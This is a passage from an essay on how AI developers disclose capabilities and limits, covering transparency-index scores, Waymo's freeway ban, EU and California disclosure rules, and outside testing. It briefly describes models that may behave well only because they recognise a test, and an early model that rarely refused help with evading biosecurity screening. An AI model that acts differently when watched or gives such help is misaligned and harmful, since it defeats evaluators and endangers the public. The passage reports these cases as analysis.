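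That estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of test transcripts, and that awareness of the test prevented misbehaviour in a further 5% of the 43%. Without that awareness, the rate would be 1% + 0.05 × 43% ≈ 3%, about three times the measured rate. If awareness had no effect on misbehaviour, the rate would still be 1%.

### The transparency index

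The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how widespread these gaps are. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Four of them concern capabilities:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Lists the capabilities it trained for after pretraining | 7 |
| Publishes capability tests at release | 12 |
| Publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 |
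| Measures and publishes the overlap between training and test data | 0 |

The average score for capabilities was 40%. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each met one of the four indicators. Without figures on the overlap between training and test data, readers can't tell how much of a high test score reflects generalisation rather than recall.

The 2025 edition has no separate score for limitations because Wan and colleagues merged that category into risks, where the average score was 32%. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The team suggests that scores for capabilities and risks differ because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

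A company could get a perfect score for capabilities without publishing a useful statement. None of the four indicators, as defined, requires success rates by condition or a list of untested conditions, so a company could meet the second by publishing a single average for each benchmark.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but companies' disclosure declined less than that drop suggests. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got the lowest scores. Disclosure probably did decline somewhat, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies no longer disclose things they used to. All 13 models have since been superseded.

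### Waymo's operating domain

A designer can also define a system's operating domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, and prevent its use outside them. Driverless cars are the best-known example. In November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis carried passengers in 13 areas of the United States but used freeways in only five: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The figures are Waymo's, as reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

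That month, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to drive around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November, calling these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo had already taken corrective action after its cars entered construction zones in May.

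Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order applied only to California. This makes sense if the cars run similar software in every city, because a weakness with road closures would also affect cars in other states.

The ban covers far more than the condition that caused the trouble. An operating domain needs boundaries that the system, or someone supervising it, can detect reliably. A car can easily tell from its map whether it is about to join a freeway. It could obey a narrower rule against freeways with construction only if it recognised the closure, which the cars had failed to do.

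Waymo's overall safety record looks very different from its record in construction zones. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Over that many miles, luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the comparison is fair, the cars have prevented many injuries on the roads they used, and a regulator who looked only at construction zones would miss this benefit.

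A self-driving fleet's overall crash record can't show how the cars behave in a rare condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and that the cars drove 0.1% of their miles near freeway construction. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would have about 1,080 injury crashes, and cars with 82% fewer would have about 194. If, near construction, the cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers, they would have about 11 more crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

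The crash record also does not include the near misses the department was counting, in which cars entered places where people were at work. Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in the record. A useful statement from Waymo would therefore give the injury-crash rate for each type of road, and the number of times its cars entered a closure for every thousand closures they encountered.

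### Disclosure rules

Several laws and codes now require some disclosure:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, and circumstances that may affect accuracy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies building on the model, and regulators on request | Intended tasks, design, inputs and outputs, training data, and for regulators also computing power and energy |
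| EU Code of Practice, documentation form | The same | The same, in a standard form |
| California's SB 53 | The public | Intended uses and restrictions, and for the largest developers, catastrophic risks |

The first rule, Article 13 of the EU AI Act, is the closest to a capability statement. It requires designers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the accuracy that the designer tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. But most customer service agents fall outside the high-risk category. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, some until December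 2027 and others until August 2028.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to give companies that build on a model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents of the documentation, such as the model's intended tasks and input format, but does not include success rates. Models released under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from this requirement unless they pose a systemic risk.

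The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Its documentation form has fields for the model's design, licence, uses, training data and energy consumption, but none for how often the model succeeds. A separate chapter of the Code covers testing for systemic risks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the model's supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the harm from an agent buying groceries without permission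 would fall far below the threshold. Anthropic's September card lists this law and the EU Code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

A company could therefore comply with both sets of rules for general-purpose models and still publish nothing like the broadband table.

### Secrecy and misuse

Companies may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold training methods, but success rates reveal little about how a company built its model. Test designers have reason to keep their questions private, because competitors might train on them, but they can still publish the results. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and faces less pressure at the frontier than OpenAI or Google.

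The commercial risk of looking worse than a competitor is harder to address. A designer who reports a 54% success rate on linked requests may lose customers to one who advertises 90% and has the same weakness. No company has much incentive to disclose such results first, which is a reason to require all of them to fill in the same form.

Information about weaknesses can also help people misuse a model, depending on the kind of failure described. Telling people that an agent misreads minus signs lets them check its prices and is of almost no use to a criminal. Publishing the exact wording that gets round a safeguard is dangerous, at least until the designer has fixed the flaw. The designer can publish the type of weakness and how often it occurs, and give the details only to people who can act on them. SB 53 similarly lets companies redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security,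 but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

### Selective reporting

The companies that sell AI also help design and promote the tests, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, and the results serve both as marketing and as evidence for regulators. A company can mislead people by publishing only its best result, even if that result is accurate. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time in each of ten conditions, with 25 trials per condition. By luck alone, the best of the ten results will average about 91%.

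Requiring designers to disclose more doesn't stop them from leaving out unfavourable results if they still choose what to disclose. It would help if they published the list of tests before running them and then reported every result, including those from abandoned tests. Deployers can also publish results from their own use, which designers don't control. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing public law gives governments the authority to continuously evaluate the systems they use.

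### Whether anyone reads the documents

Few deployers will read a 200-page system card. Reading it at two minutes a page would take nearly seven hours, and the next version may appear within months, as Fable 5.2 did. People who do read the results may still draw the wrong conclusions, since users tend to generalise too far from a few answers.

But a document can be useful even if only specialists read it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a Norwegian research centre compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they were. Reviewers, insurers and purchasing departments can make similar comparisons on everyone else's behalf. Designers could also put a one-page table like the broadband example at the front and publish the figures as a data file, so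 that deployers can apply their own weights.

### Outside verification

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. Readers may reasonably want someone else to check such results, and major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access. But access may not be enough, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title. An evaluator may receive an early version of the model, have only a few days to test it, or lack permission to publish. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, adds that a model capable of deception might behave well only because it recognises the test. Apollo therefore argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

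Outside access can produce evidence, as a recent case shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model would help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested several versions with different safeguards. An early version, tested with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published its findings on 2 December.

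The report has much of what a capability statement needs, including the dates, the versions and a known failure. But it leaves open whether the repair generalises, which a deployer should ask after any such repair. OpenAI had learned of the weakness through the same test that the model later passed. LIBERO-Plus showed that robot models can improve on the changes they train for and gain nothing on a similar test, so a new set of requests would be better evidence of generalisation.
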